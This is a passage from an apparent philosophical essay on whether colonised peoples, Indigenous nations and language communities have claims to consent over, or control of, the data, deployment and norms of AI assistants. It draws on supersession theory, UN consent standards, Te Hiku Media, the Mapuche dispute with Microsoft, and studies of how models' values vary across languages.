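Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, argues that changed circumstances can make a situation just even though it began unjustly. Suppose two groups each own a waterhole, and one group forces its way into using the other's. Then a drought dries up every waterhole except the one both groups use. The intruders did wrong, but they would die without water, so justice now requires the owners to share. Waldron calls this the supersession of the injustice. He applies the idea to land that settlers took from Indigenous peoples, where millions of others have since built their lives.

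Waldron's argument weakens a claim to a say over AI much less than a claim to land, because land is scarce, whereas two peoples can use assistants with different norms without taking anything from each other. The argument would matter more if a people demanded control over the default that everyone uses. Patton argues in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession* that Waldron has shown only that a distribution of property can become just in certain limited circumstances. That conclusion does not cover the loss of a voice in one's children's schooling, which is not a distribution of property.

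Waldron also extended the argument to sovereignty. People now expect governments to do many things they did not do in 1840, and Waldron resists returning power to bodies that cannot do them. A ministry might object in the same way to giving power to a regional board that has no engineers. But the board can hire engineers, and it may lack them because of how the state has treated the region. In that case, it would be perverse to let the state rely on a weakness it caused.

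Even where supersession occurs, it need not cancel every obligation. *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* (Harrison 2021) distinguishes restitution, which returns what someone took, from reparation, which makes up for the wrong in other ways. In Lambrecht's example, a thief who has destroyed a stolen bicycle can't return it, but he still owes its owner money and an apology. Similarly, nobody can give the region back the generations of speakers it lost, but the state could still pay for recordings, teachers and a text collection. Waldron now agrees that a claim to compensation for the original wrong can survive supersession.

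The philosopher Esme Murdock argues that talk of superseded sovereignty treats colonial injustice and Indigenous nations as though they belonged to the past, when settler colonialism continues. Waldron replies that if the injustice continues, supersession has not yet occurred, so the principle still holds. This reply is logically correct, but it concedes a great deal in practice, because a people that still has no control over its schools can object to its present situation without having to show that an old claim has survived.

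### Unjust structures without a single culprit

Iris Marion Young, whose account of non-domination gives peoples a right to negotiate, offers a way to hold AI developers responsible for addressing colonial injustice without blaming them for causing it. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she argues that many people can produce an injustice together while each follows accepted rules. Shoppers who buy clothes made in sweatshops are not guilty of the abuse there, but they take part in the system that produces it and so share a responsibility to change it. Those who have more power to change the system, or who gain more from it, have to do more.

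On this view, a leading developer has a large share of responsibility because it decides which languages to test and whose advice to seek, and a ministry has a share too. This account fits AI better than inherited guilt does, but the duty is less precise. Young asks people to act together for reform, and a developer could say it had done its part by funding a few data sets. The region could not demand a specific sum or power.

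Catherine Lu makes a related argument in *Justice and Reconciliation in World Politics* (2017). Lu thinks talk of colonialism's "legacy" can hide unjust structures that still exist, and that repair should target those structures. But some unjust structures have no colonial origin, and they deserve as much attention. If the neighbouring region has just as little say over the assistant, Lu's reasoning gives it much the same claim to reform. The structural approach makes it easier to explain why developers must act, but it weakens the case for putting formerly colonised peoples first.

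The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò gives history a larger role. *Reconsidering Reparations* (2022) argues that slavery and colonialism built a world economy that still channels advantages to some people and disadvantages to others. On this view, reparation means building a just order to replace it, and those who inherited the advantages should bear more of the burden. This gives wealthy states and companies a reason to contribute even if they did nothing wrong themselves. Because Táíwò is concerned with the global distribution of resources and power, the argument supports sharing computing power at least as well as it supports a local veto over an AI assistant's advice.

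### Control, or the means to use it?

A remedy should fit the wrong. If a state suppressed a language, it should help pay for dictionaries, recordings and teachers. If a company took data, it should pay for the data or delete it. Control over norms fits best where the wrong was taking away a people's power to decide how its children are raised and schooled. The state did this in the region too, so the region can reasonably ask for both money and authority.

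Either could be nearly useless without the other. Varshney makes the point with the story of Ekalavya, from the Hindu epic the *Mahābhārata*. A royal teacher refuses to teach Ekalavya archery, so he teaches himself in front of a statue of the teacher. The teacher later demands his right thumb as a fee, and Ekalavya can no longer use what he has learned. Similarly, a community may have permission to adapt a model but no computers to do it with. It may also lack enough text. Jacaranda Health, an organisation in East Africa, adapted Meta's Llama 2 by training it on 322 million tokens (short chunks of text) in Kiswahili. Kiswahili has tens of millions of speakers, and many smaller languages have far less text.

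If a developer gives a community money but no authority, the developer still makes the choices. It could spend generously on the region's language and produce an assistant that speaks it fluently but gives the same advice as before. Mohamed and colleagues therefore want communities to help design systems from the start, and call for solidarity rather than benevolence. Their proposals would give communities more influence, but they do not say that a people may overrule the developer.

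### Priority, and the peoples no empire ruled

Colonial injustice can help decide which peoples get priority. Suppose a government fund can pay for three text collections and five peoples apply, all with similar needs. If the government once suppressed two of the five languages, it has a good reason to fund those two first. But history shouldn't always decide. A people with no colonial past whose language is about to disappear may need the money more urgently than a larger, formerly colonized people whose language has recovered.

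Peoples that escaped colonial rule cannot appeal to the historical argument. Thailand never became a European colony, yet a Thai pupil may get the same foreign advice from an AI as a pupil in a former colony. If only a past wrong could justify a say over AI values, Thailand would have no claim, which is hard to believe. Its claim has to rest on its public culture or on its objection to living under a foreign company's discretion.

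The same is true of the two regions. The state beat one region's children for speaking their language, so it owes that region money and help that it doesn't owe the other. But if a people should decide what its schools teach about family duty, each region should decide that for its own schools.

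## What would free, prior and informed consent to AI require?

Many of the peoples whom colonial rule harmed most are Indigenous, and international law already offers them a standard for decisions that others make about them. Under this standard, called free, prior and informed consent, measures that affect an Indigenous people need its agreement, given without pressure, in advance and with full knowledge. States and courts have mostly applied it to mines, dams and logging. Indigenous organisations now want it to cover AI too.

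### Where the standard comes from

The main source for free, prior and informed consent is the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the United Nations (2007) adopted by 144 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it but later endorsed it. Like other General Assembly resolutions, the declaration does not bind states by itself, though some courts use it to interpret binding laws.

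Article 3 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives Indigenous peoples the right to self-determination, in the same words that the two international human rights Covenants use for all peoples. Article 4 adds a right to self-government in their internal and local affairs, and Article 18 lets them take part in decisions affecting their rights through representatives they choose themselves. Under Article 19, states must consult them in good faith "in order to obtain" their consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. Article 32 sets a similar requirement for projects on their land. Article 31 gives them control over their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, and Article 11 requires redress for cultural and spiritual property taken without their consent.

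A government that puts an AI assistant in an Indigenous people's schools is taking an administrative measure, so Article 19 plausibly applies. Article 19 places no duty on a company that releases an assistant to the public.

The International Labour Organization's *C169 Indigenous and Tribal Peoples Convention* (1989), usually called ILO 169, is binding, but only about two dozen countries have ratified it, and the United States and China are not among them. The convention requires governments to consult with the aim of reaching agreement or consent. It also lets peoples set their own priorities for development as it affects their "beliefs, institutions and spiritual well-being", and requires respect for the integrity of their values. This wording fits AI values better than the articles on land do.

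The best-known judgment on consent is *Saramaka People v. Suriname*, which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided in November 2007. The Saramaka descend from Africans who escaped slavery and settled in the rainforest, where the state let companies log and mine. The Court held that Suriname had to consult them about such projects and, for large projects with a major impact on their territory, also obtain their consent according to their own customs. *Ten years after ground-breaking ruling the Saramaka are still fighting*, published by the organization Both ENDS, found that Suriname was still not applying the standard a decade later.

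The Court based its decision on the Saramaka's right to property. A people does not own its members' conversations with an assistant the way it owns a forest, so the judgment has little direct bearing on AI. It applies much better to data centres, which use land and water. *Data centers are booming. Indigenous leaders want help protecting their lands* (Gabay, 2026) reports that some Indigenous peoples object to inadequate consultation over these centres, while others welcome them for the income. But a people that kept a data centre off its land could still get the same advice from the models the centre would have run.

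### A veto, or a duty to seek agreement?

The Declaration does not specify what happens if a state consults a people properly and they still refuse. On one reading, the state may not go ahead; on the other, it may do so after making a genuine effort to reach agreement.

Canadian courts have leaned towards the second reading. In 2025, after a challenge by the Kebaowek First Nation, the Federal Court quashed a federal commission's approval of a nuclear waste site. Fasken's *The Federal Court Finds That FPIC Is Not a Veto* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that the court described consent as a "right to a robust process". Another firm, Torys (2026), explains that this meant deep consultation aimed at an arrangement both sides could accept. The ruling is striking because the Declaration is unusually firm about hazardous waste. Under Article 29, states are to ensure that nobody stores it on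 Indigenous land without consent. The case went to appeal, and according to First Peoples Law's *Making Space for Free, Prior, and Informed Consent in Canada* (2026), it is still uncertain how the standard works in practice.

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is a group of seven experts, separate from the UN body that studied AI and the right to development. Its study *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018) regards the argument about vetoes as a distraction that weakens the standard, but its own position is close to a veto. A state that goes ahead after a refusal enters a "legal grey area" and has to prove that overriding the people's rights is necessary and proportionate. Commercial gain alone is not enough. The study also warns against treating participation as agreement. Norway's Supreme Court once cited the Sámi Parliament's participation in support of a decision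 to which the Parliament had not consented. The risk of participation being used this way gives a people a reason not to take part.

The dispute over vetoes matters less for some uses of AI than for others. A mine on one people's land may supply copper or jobs to a whole country, so a refusal would deprive other people of those benefits. A people that keeps an assistant out of its own clinic deprives no one else of anything, so even someone who rejects vetoes over mines could accept that one. A veto over a model's worldwide release would affect everybody and need a far stronger justification.

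### Free of what, and prior to what?

The Expert Mechanism counts intimidation and manipulation as pressure, and adds that a consultation must not restrict a people's access to services it already has. With AI, the pressure is more likely to be commercial. A supplier might build an assistant into a clinic's records software and then stop supporting the version without it. Google put American schools in a similar position over its search engine. A people can freely turn down an ordinary sales offer, but it is much less free to refuse if it would lose something it relies on.

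"Prior" is harder to define, because a model goes through several stages. The Expert Mechanism wants consultation to start while a project is still being designed, before the crucial details are settled. It is too late for that with text already used to train today's models, so a people can only seek redress or set terms for future collection.

Requiring every people's consent before training or release would be unworkable. A speaker from the UN's telecommunications agency put the world's Indigenous population at over 476 million people, with about 5,000 cultures, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of a July 2026 meeting. Suppose each of 5,000 peoples had a 99.9% chance of agreeing to a release, and that they decided independently. The chance that all of them would agree is

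$$0.999^{5000}\approx 0.007,$$

or less than 1%. The percentage is invented, but the difficulty does not depend on it much. One refusal would also keep the model from the thousands of peoples who had said yes.

The 2018 study describes a "sliding scale" that avoids this result. A people's say grows with the effect on its rights, and its consent becomes necessary when the effect is significant and direct. On this scale, developers should consult Indigenous peoples before they train and release a general model, while a clinic or school that serves one people should obtain that people's consent before using the model.

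Consent to one version of a model does not obviously cover the next. According to the study, consent must be ongoing and cover each phase of a project. A people could therefore approve one version for a year and require new tests before any replacement. This works if the model runs on the people's own computers or the developer agrees to keep the old version available, but not if the developer can change the model without notice.

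### How much can anyone know in advance?

According to the study, a people should learn a project's nature, size, pace, reversibility and scope, along with all potential harm. But no developer can list every output a general model will produce. If "informed" required full prediction, nobody could consent to such a model or to a new medicine.

A more reasonable requirement is that the people learns what the developer knows, what it does not know, and how the model answers the people's own questions. Tests can put rough limits on the remaining risk. If a model answers $n$ typical questions without a serious error, and $p$ is its true error rate, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

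$$p\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 questions without a serious error, the people could be about 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below 1%. At 40 questions a day, a rate of 1% would still mean a serious error every two or three days. The calculation assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones. Since Didenko and colleagues found that models' values shift with the role they play, the people should test every role it plans to allow.

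Reversibility is especially important. A clinic can quickly stop using an assistant, but removing a people's stories from a trained model is much harder. This is a reason to demand more certainty before handing over data than before trying out a product.

### Whose agreement counts?

The Expert Mechanism treats consent as a safeguard for collective rights that individuals cannot exercise on their own. A people gives consent through institutions it has chosen, by its own procedures. Individual members agreeing to an app's terms of service therefore cannot count as a people's consent, however many of them agree. At the July meeting, the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus objected in its *EMRIP19* (2026) statement that consent cannot be reduced to "clicking a box". Another delegation asked how to guard against falsified or AI-generated consent.

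Finding the right institution can be difficult. Saramaka land belongs to clans that manage it independently, but a witness told the Inter-American Court that the other clans could stop any clan from selling its land, because the territory ultimately belongs to the whole people. Suriname argued that this system was too unclear to recognise in law. The Court answered that the state had a duty to ask the Saramaka to clarify it. A developer could likewise ask a people how it makes decisions instead of choosing a convenient spokesman. Disagreement within a people about who speaks for it is a larger problem.

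### Consent to data, to a system and to its norms

A people can consent to the use of its data without agreeing to have an AI system in its institutions, and it can accept the system without accepting the system's norms. So far, only consent to data use has much established practice.

That practice rests on Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to own, control, access and possess data that come from them or concern them. A second study from the same experts, the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), extends this sovereignty to AI models. It also recommends the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance released in 2019. CARE stands for:

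- collective benefit, so that the people gains from the use of its data;
- authority to control, so that the people decides how others use them;
- responsibility, which those who use the data owe to the people;
- ethics, which puts the people's rights and well-being first at every stage.

In 2024, the Saami Council adopted its own principles on ownership and access, based on CARE. Māori experts have designed a data governance model for New Zealand's public service, though the study reports that government agencies have made little use of it.

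Local Contexts, a non-profit organisation, provides labels that communities can attach to recordings, photographs or genetic samples to say where the material comes from and how others may use it. Museums can also post notices acknowledging a people's interest in a collection. In 2026, Local Contexts and Creative Commons published Anderson, Hudson and colleagues' *Guía para la gestión de información y colecciones de origen indígena*. Its cover photograph, which belongs partly to the Penobscot Nation, carries labels for attribution, outreach and non-commercial use. The guide says there can be good reasons not to digitise or share heritage at all, even when copyright no longer protects it.

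These tools depend heavily on goodwill. A label states a community's terms, but an automated program that gathers text for training can copy the material without the label. Noelani Arista, a historian of Hawai‘i who spoke at the July meeting, said that people who use the term "data sovereignty" hardly agree on what it means, and that most standards are guidelines without legal force. The 2025 study's definition of Indigenous data is also very broad. It covers any information that "may affect" Indigenous peoples, which could include a national budget, though a people has a much stronger claim to control recordings of its ceremonies.

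Refusal also has a drawback, because models will go on learning about a people from outsiders if it withholds its texts. Terms that allow some uses and forbid others partly avoid this problem. The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, for example, keeps its language recordings under a licence that forbids using them for surveillance or discrimination.

A people with perfect control over its data would still have little control over the norms it receives from AI. Its members may get advice on how to treat their parents from a model that learned nothing from the people's own texts, because the model learned those norms from everyone else's. Consent to a deployed system addresses this more directly, since a people can refuse the system or attach conditions. Consent to norms would also require the people to see how the model behaves on matters important to them and agree to that behaviour.

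The Declaration offers some support for this. Article 8 directs states to prevent actions with the "aim or effect" of depriving a people of its cultural values, so proving the effect would be enough without proving that a developer meant harm. Nobody has yet proved such an effect. Article 35 gives Indigenous peoples the right to determine individuals' responsibilities to their communities. An assistant that advises people on what they owe one another touches on that subject, but it doesn't determine their responsibilities.

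### What Indigenous bodies are asking for

The boldest demand came in a September 2026 article by Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park in the UN's magazine, *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2026). They want consent built into every stage of an AI system, from design and deployment to evaluation and revision. They also want Indigenous people to sit as decision-makers on the bodies that set standards and audit systems, not only to be consulted. Some knowledge, they say, should never be digitized. But they do not explain how a developer could obtain consent from thousands of peoples for one general model.

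Speakers made similar calls at the Expert Mechanism's July session in Geneva. Maren Nystad Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway asked for consent throughout an AI system's life and questioned whose values the few dominant companies build into their models. A speaker for the Khmer Krom of the Mekong Delta warned that because Vietnam does not recognise them as Indigenous, a model trained on the country's official records may repeat that view as fact. No rule about data ownership would correct this, because the records belong to the state.

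Several governments endorsed consent at the session, but in terms that leave them considerable discretion. Canada promised to support self-determination over AI "in Indigenous contexts", which may not include an assistant that everyone uses. Mexico said it was drafting a general law on Indigenous rights, with provisions on AI training, and would consult 16,728 communities about it. New Zealand's statement dealt with the growth of the Māori economy and did not mention consent. Most speakers discussed data, languages and data centres, and few asked for control over a model's norms.

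Native nations in the United States can make their own rules without waiting for the UN. Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence* describes a November 2025 guidebook on tribal digital sovereignty, meaning a nation's authority over its data, models, code, contracts and data centres. The guidebook's values include caring for data as though they were relatives, and it calls for consent wherever a project affects a nation. It is not law, and the governments of the 575 federally recognised tribes may adopt very different rules.

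### A clinic on tribal land

Suppose a tribal government runs a clinic for 6,000 people and cannot hire enough nurses. The clinic wants a general-purpose AI assistant to draft notes after appointments and answer patients' messages at night. Some families believe nobody should speak bluntly about death to a sick person. Many patients use traditional medicines, and Article 24 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives them the right to keep doing so. Under Article 23, Indigenous peoples have the right to help shape the health programmes that affect them and to run them as far as possible.

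The tribal council starts the consent process before the clinic has chosen a product. It gives its health board money for an independent adviser, and the board asks nurses, elders and patients to write 300 test questions. The supplier explains which tests it has run and admits that it cannot predict every answer. The board finds that the assistant writes good notes but dismisses traditional medicines, and that it tells a patient her chances of survival before asking whether she wants to know.

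The council can now make three decisions. On data, it forbids the supplier to train on patients' messages and requires their deletion when the contract ends. On the system, it approves note drafting straight away but allows night messages only as a six-month trial, with a nurse on call. On norms, it writes instructions for the assistant to ask what a patient wants to hear and whether a relative should be present, and to discuss traditional medicines respectfully while warning clearly of dangerous interactions. The board then repeats its tests, because an instruction may not work as intended.

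The standard works well here because one institution makes a definite choice, a recognised government can refuse, and the product can be removed. The council can make the contract lapse unless it renews its consent, and can require the supplier to leave the approved version unchanged until then. The council's consent does not replace the patient's, so she can still ask for a human nurse. The council also may not use its authority to deny her care, because Article 24 gives every Indigenous individual the right to access health services without discrimination.

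The contract does not cover every risk. At the July meeting, one technology founder warned that American law can compel companies under its jurisdiction to hand over data wherever they store it, and said that consent "cannot survive a foreign subpoena". A people that wants firmer protection could run a downloaded model on its own computers, but the clinic would then need staff to maintain it.

### The model already on every phone

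That evening, the patient asks the assistant on her phone the same question that the clinic's assistant had handled carefully. The phone assistant gives her survival rates at once. The council did not approve this assistant, and the council's instructions do not apply to it.

Suppose the clinic's assistant answers 280 questions a week, while half of the 6,000 residents each ask a phone assistant one health question. The clinic's share of the total is

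$$\frac{280}{280+3{,}000}\approx 8.5\%.$$

The council would have consented to less than a tenth of the AI health advice its people receive. The figures are invented, but any community where most adults use these assistants will face the same problem. For the phone assistant, there was also no project, application for approval or date by which anyone could have asked for consent.

The council could try to block such assistants, but few people would accept a government deciding what they may ask in private. Article 16 of the Declaration also weighs against blocking, since it gives Indigenous peoples access to all non-Indigenous media without discrimination. Indigenous peoples in voluntary isolation are an exception. The Expert Mechanism treats their avoidance of outsiders as a possible refusal of consent, which states should respect.

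One reply is to require consent only when institutions use AI. Schools, clinics, courts and welfare offices would need a people's agreement before using an assistant with its members, while adults could use whatever they liked at home. A patient does not choose her clinic's assistant, and may trust it more because the clinic offers it. Its answers can also go into her medical record or delay her treatment. The power to refuse is worth having in these places even if, as critics may object, it covers only a small share of the advice people get from AI.

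A people could publish its own guidance on subjects such as illness and mourning, and developers could have their assistants offer to follow it when a user says she belongs to that people. Because the user would choose, developers would not have to guess her identity or impose a community's norms on someone who has left it. This would give the people influence over the advice, but it would not be free, prior and informed consent, because the people could not refuse the model.

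In the school case, much depends on whether the minority is Indigenous. If it is, Article 14 of the Declaration supports its right to control its own schools, and the ministry should have sought its consent before installing the assistant. If it is a non-Indigenous national minority, neither the Declaration nor ILO 169 normally applies, even if the same assistant gives its eldest daughters the same advice. The minority could still ask for a similar power to refuse in its schools, but it would have to defend that request on other grounds.

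## Do speakers of a language have a claim over AI in that language?

A minority that cannot invoke the rights of Indigenous peoples may still base a claim on its language. Its speakers could ask for a model that works well in the language, for control over the recordings and texts used to train it, or for authority over the norms the model follows when it uses the language. They can have one of these without the others. For example, ChatGPT already writes fluent Māori, but Māori people do not control the text it was trained on or the advice it gives.

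### Why would a language give anyone a right?

One theory holds that people's language is part of who they are. *Liberal Nationalism and the Objectivity of National Culture* (Daniel, 2025) traces this theory to liberal nationalists such as Kymlicka, who argue that culture gives people the options they choose between, so a state that ignores a minority's language weakens its speakers' ability to run their own lives. Critics object that speakers of one language have less in common than this suggests. For example, a British and a French conspiracy theorist may share more of a worldview with each other than with their compatriots.

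Daniel replies that languages contain different concepts, which influence how their speakers think. Hawaiian, for example, uses the same word for a father and for the brothers of either parent. A model that always translated it as "father" could misunderstand whom a user was talking about, and perhaps whom she felt bound to look after. This is a good reason to want a model that knows the language well, but a weaker reason to give its speakers authority over moral advice. Daniel also mentions the English phrase "an eye for an eye", but many people who use it oppose revenge.

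A second theory treats language as a tool of communication. In *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs welcomes the spread of English because people in different countries need a common language to argue about shared problems. If only communication mattered, a perfect translation program would satisfy everyone. But Van Parijs also cares about fairness and dignity, and would let each language community insist on its own language in the schools and public life of its territory. His view supports providing a school assistant that works in the minority region's language, regardless of what the assistant says about eldest daughters.

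Patten's *Equal Recognition* (2014) argues from fairness between citizens that a state that supports the majority's language should offer comparable support to minority languages, roughly in proportion to demand. The aim is to give speakers a fair chance to live as they wish, and a language may still decline if its speakers choose to use another. The number of speakers matters, as it did for Raz, but a small group gets less support instead of none.

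Patten's argument applies more easily to governments than to companies, because a developer that sells an English-language product doesn't govern anyone. Norway's government has launched a national AI initiative, and a speaker at the United Nations meeting in July 2026 said the Sámi Parliament must be part of it so that new language models reflect Sámi realities. If Norway pays for models in Norwegian, Patten's principle gives Sámi speakers a claim to comparable help.

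### Getting a model to work

Iceland asked OpenAI for help with its language, and in 2023 OpenAI announced a partnership with the Icelandic government. The Icelandic company Miðeind recruited 40 volunteers to compare GPT-4's answers in Icelandic and correct their grammar and their knowledge of the country. This gave a population of under 400,000 a better product, but OpenAI still decided what to do with the corrections and how the model should behave.

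Other communities collect the data themselves. Volunteers who speak Formosan languages, the Indigenous languages of Taiwan, have recorded speech for Mozilla's Common Voice project, which Miole and Park praise as community-led in their United Nations article. Common Voice has traditionally let anyone use its recordings for any purpose. That makes it easier for developers to support a small language, but the volunteers can't stop a company from using their voices in a product they dislike.

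The First Languages AI Reality project at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, is building speech recognition for Indigenous languages across North America and wants communities to keep control of their data. Its leader, Michael Running Wolf, described one difficulty in Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*. A tribe in the United States can restrict data collection on its reservation but has no authority outside it, and many speakers live or publish elsewhere. Running Wolf suggests data cooperatives, which could bargain with companies and pay communities for what they contribute.

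### Te Hiku Media: who decides what counts as a mistake?

Te Hiku Media began as a tribal radio station in the far north of New Zealand and has archived its broadcasts since 1990. It now makes software that turns spoken te reo Māori, the Māori language, into text. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that the software's word error rate fell from 27% to 10% as its design improved and its training recordings grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. The error rate is

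$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N},$$

where $S$ is the number of wrong words, $D$ the number of missing words, $I$ the number of extra words, and $N$ the number of words the speakers actually said.

The error-rate formula weights every mistake equally, which can hide a serious one. One new version of the software dropped fewer words when the speaker changed, and its error rate fell. But many native speakers in the region pronounce "wh" as "h", and the new version no longer transcribed their speech reliably. It turned *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which makes no sense.

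In a hypothetical example, the old version makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 words. The new version recovers 30 missing words but splits five regional words in two, and each split adds one wrong word and one extra word. It makes 80 mistakes, so its error rate falls from 10% to 8% even though it now fails people who speak the local dialect.

Te Hiku answers to five tribes in the far north, and it held back the new version until further training had fixed the fault. It would have tolerated confusion between the words *ko* and *kua*, because the sentences were still grammatical. A company that looked only at the error rate would probably have released the software at once. Speakers could better judge which mistakes their community could accept, which is a good argument for giving them authority over how a model uses their language.

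### The licence and the objection to outside models

Under its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, whose name refers to guardianship, Te Hiku Media lets outsiders use its tools only if their aims fit Māori customs and values. Te Hiku remains the guardian of the tools, and people who submit data remain the guardians of that data. According to *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024), users must also sign a binding agreement not to mine Māori data or use the tools to build their own collections of Māori language. Te Hiku refuses open access on the grounds that outsiders would gain most, since many Māori lack the resources to benefit from it.

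In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. About 1,381 of those hours, or 0.2%, were in Māori. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, objected on behalf of Te Hiku's Papa Reo project. Their main questions, quoted in Willison (2023), were where OpenAI got its Indigenous data and who gave the company the right to build a model from that data and release it.

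Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, went further and told Context that it is "up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori". That claim would apply even to a model whose makers had paid every speaker they recorded. Some Māori speakers may want Siri to understand them now, so collective control could conflict with access. The same conflict arose in *Māori language governance & removal*, where mmitchell, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, proposed retraining Whisper without Māori. Retraining would respect the objection but take a working tool away from speakers, and it would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

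Te Hiku has a strong claim over its archive because it and its contributors made the recordings. Someone who learns Māori gains no say over the archive, however fluent she becomes. A claim over the language as a whole needs more support. Kukutai notes that New Zealand law recognises the language as a treasure belonging to the Māori people, and that the state suppressed it for decades. But the country has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and Te Hiku's agreement binds only those who sign it.

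### Can a people own its language?

The Mapuche of southern Chile tried to enforce a broader claim against Microsoft. In 2003 the company agreed with the Chilean government to translate Windows into Mapudungun, a language with about 400,000 speakers. Two years later, traditional Mapuche leaders wrote to Bill Gates (*Mapuche letter to Bill Gates*, mapuche.nl, 2005). They accepted that the project showed good will but called the use of their heritage "intellectual piracy". They appealed to self-determination and complained that nobody had consulted the Mapuche people. Microsoft launched the software in October 2006, and the Mapuche leader Aucan Huilcaman took legal action. OhmyNews reported that a court in Temuco agreed that November to consider the case.

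Long's *Chilean Mapuches in language row with Microsoft* (2006) observed that the dispute raised the question of whether anyone can own a language. Ownership would be a bad fit, because an owner can normally sell what it owns and keep others from using it, and few people think the Mapuche could sell Mapudungun or forbid a Chilean neighbour to learn it. Millaleo Hérnandez, in *Conocimiento mapuche y derechos de propiedad intelectual*, describes a different kind of right, under which a people may share its cultural heritage by collective consent and later withdraw that consent, but can never sell the heritage. This avoids the problem of sale, though a power to withdraw consent would still be alarming if it covered ordinary speech.

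The leaders had a more specific complaint about spelling. Mapudungun has several competing alphabets, and Microsoft used one called Azümchefe. Zapata (2006), in *Microsoft y Google tras un mercado originario*, reports that the state agency for Indigenous development had adopted it in 2003 and expected the software to help revive the language. Desiderio Catriquir, who taught in a bilingual education programme, called the agency's decision hasty and said the alphabet didn't represent the language's sounds. Doyle (2009), in *Políticas tecnológicas y diversidad cultural*, warned that Windows would favour one way of writing over the others.

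Speakers can make this complaint without owning the language. An operating system used in schools and offices can settle a spelling dispute that speakers are still having, so they had good reason to expect to be heard. *When language met law* (2006), a post on the blog of the language archive PARADISEC, guessed that the Mapuche wanted recognition and consultation more than money. But consultation would not have produced one agreed answer, because Mapuche people disagreed about the alphabet.

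### Licences and data commons

Some African researchers have tried to write community control into data licences. The Nwulite Obodo licence, from the University of Pretoria, gives users in developing countries easier terms than users in rich ones, who must offer something in return. Under the Esethu licence, first used for recordings of isiXhosa, companies from outside Africa pay for commercial use, and the money supports further data collection. These terms let local developers build on the data without giving it away to foreign ones. The licences cover who uses the data and who profits from it, but not the norms of models trained on it.

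In 2026 Microsoft joined UNESCO and The GovLab, a research group on governance and technology, in launching the New Commons Incubator, which aims to strengthen Indigenous control over language and cultural data (The Living Library, *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*). A data commons is a shared arrangement through which a community sets the terms for using its data. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), the incubator offers five or six Indigenous-led projects six months of online training and mentoring. This may help a few communities negotiate better terms, but the incubator binds no company, and the communities still have less money and bargaining power than the firms that want their data.

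### Does a model change its values with the language?

If a model already followed each language community's norms when it used the community's language, speakers would have less to ask for. Jeripity Venkata tested this by sending models the same dilemmas in English and in the local language, stating the user's country each time. In the local language, Claude's advice was about 0.14 points less individualist on a five-point scale, while Gemini's was more individualist by the same amount. OpenAI's model showed no clear change. Stating the country had a larger effect than changing the language.

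Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, studied JEV, a model that gives a probability for each possible answer and writes no text. They had it answer 24 survey questions as twelve Saudi and twelve matching American characters, in English and in Arabic. The Saudi answers differed from the American ones in the direction a standard index of national cultures would predict, but the difference was smaller in Arabic, mainly because of the language of the questions. Haslett and colleagues found something closer to the opposite on the World Values Survey, where using a nationality's own language helped models answer as people of that nationality.

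The studies used different models, languages and questions, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Together they suggest that language is an unreliable guide to a model's values. A developer could train a model to adapt more strongly, but might then teach it stereotypes. Jeripity Venkata found that all three models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than survey answers suggest they are.

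### One language, many peoples

Even a perfectly adaptable model would need to know whose norms to follow. In Jeripity Venkata's index of individualism, which draws on five survey questions and runs from 1 to 5, Nigeria scores 1.94 and the United States 3.52. The study used English for both. A single English-language norm halfway between them would be

$$\frac{1.94+3.52}{2}=2.73,$$

which is 0.79 away from each country. That is slightly more than the average gap of 0.76 that the study found between the models' advice and local values. A vote among all English speakers might settle on such a norm and suit neither country.

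Arabic and Spanish raise the same problem. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares models' Arabic answers with surveys from Egypt, Jordan and Morocco separately, and does the same for Spanish answers with surveys from Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. Moroccans have no more right to decide what an assistant tells Egyptians about marriage than Americans do.

A small language can also contain several groups that want to decide for themselves. Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, helped build a synthetic voice for one Māori dialect from less than eight hours of recordings of one woman, Ngaringi Katipa. IEEE Spectrum's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that Keegan wants the three tribes Katipa belongs to, not the university, to be the voice's guardians. He also hopes individual tribes will eventually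 have their own language models, and doesn't want one model for all Māori speakers.

Many people also think and write in more than one language. The girl with the university offer may speak the minority's language with her parents but write to the assistant in the majority's language, because she learned chemistry and essay-writing in it. If the assistant's norms depended on the language it was using, its advice about what she owes her parents would change when she switched languages. A classmate whose family had just moved from the capital might learn the local language and start getting advice based on norms his family had never held.

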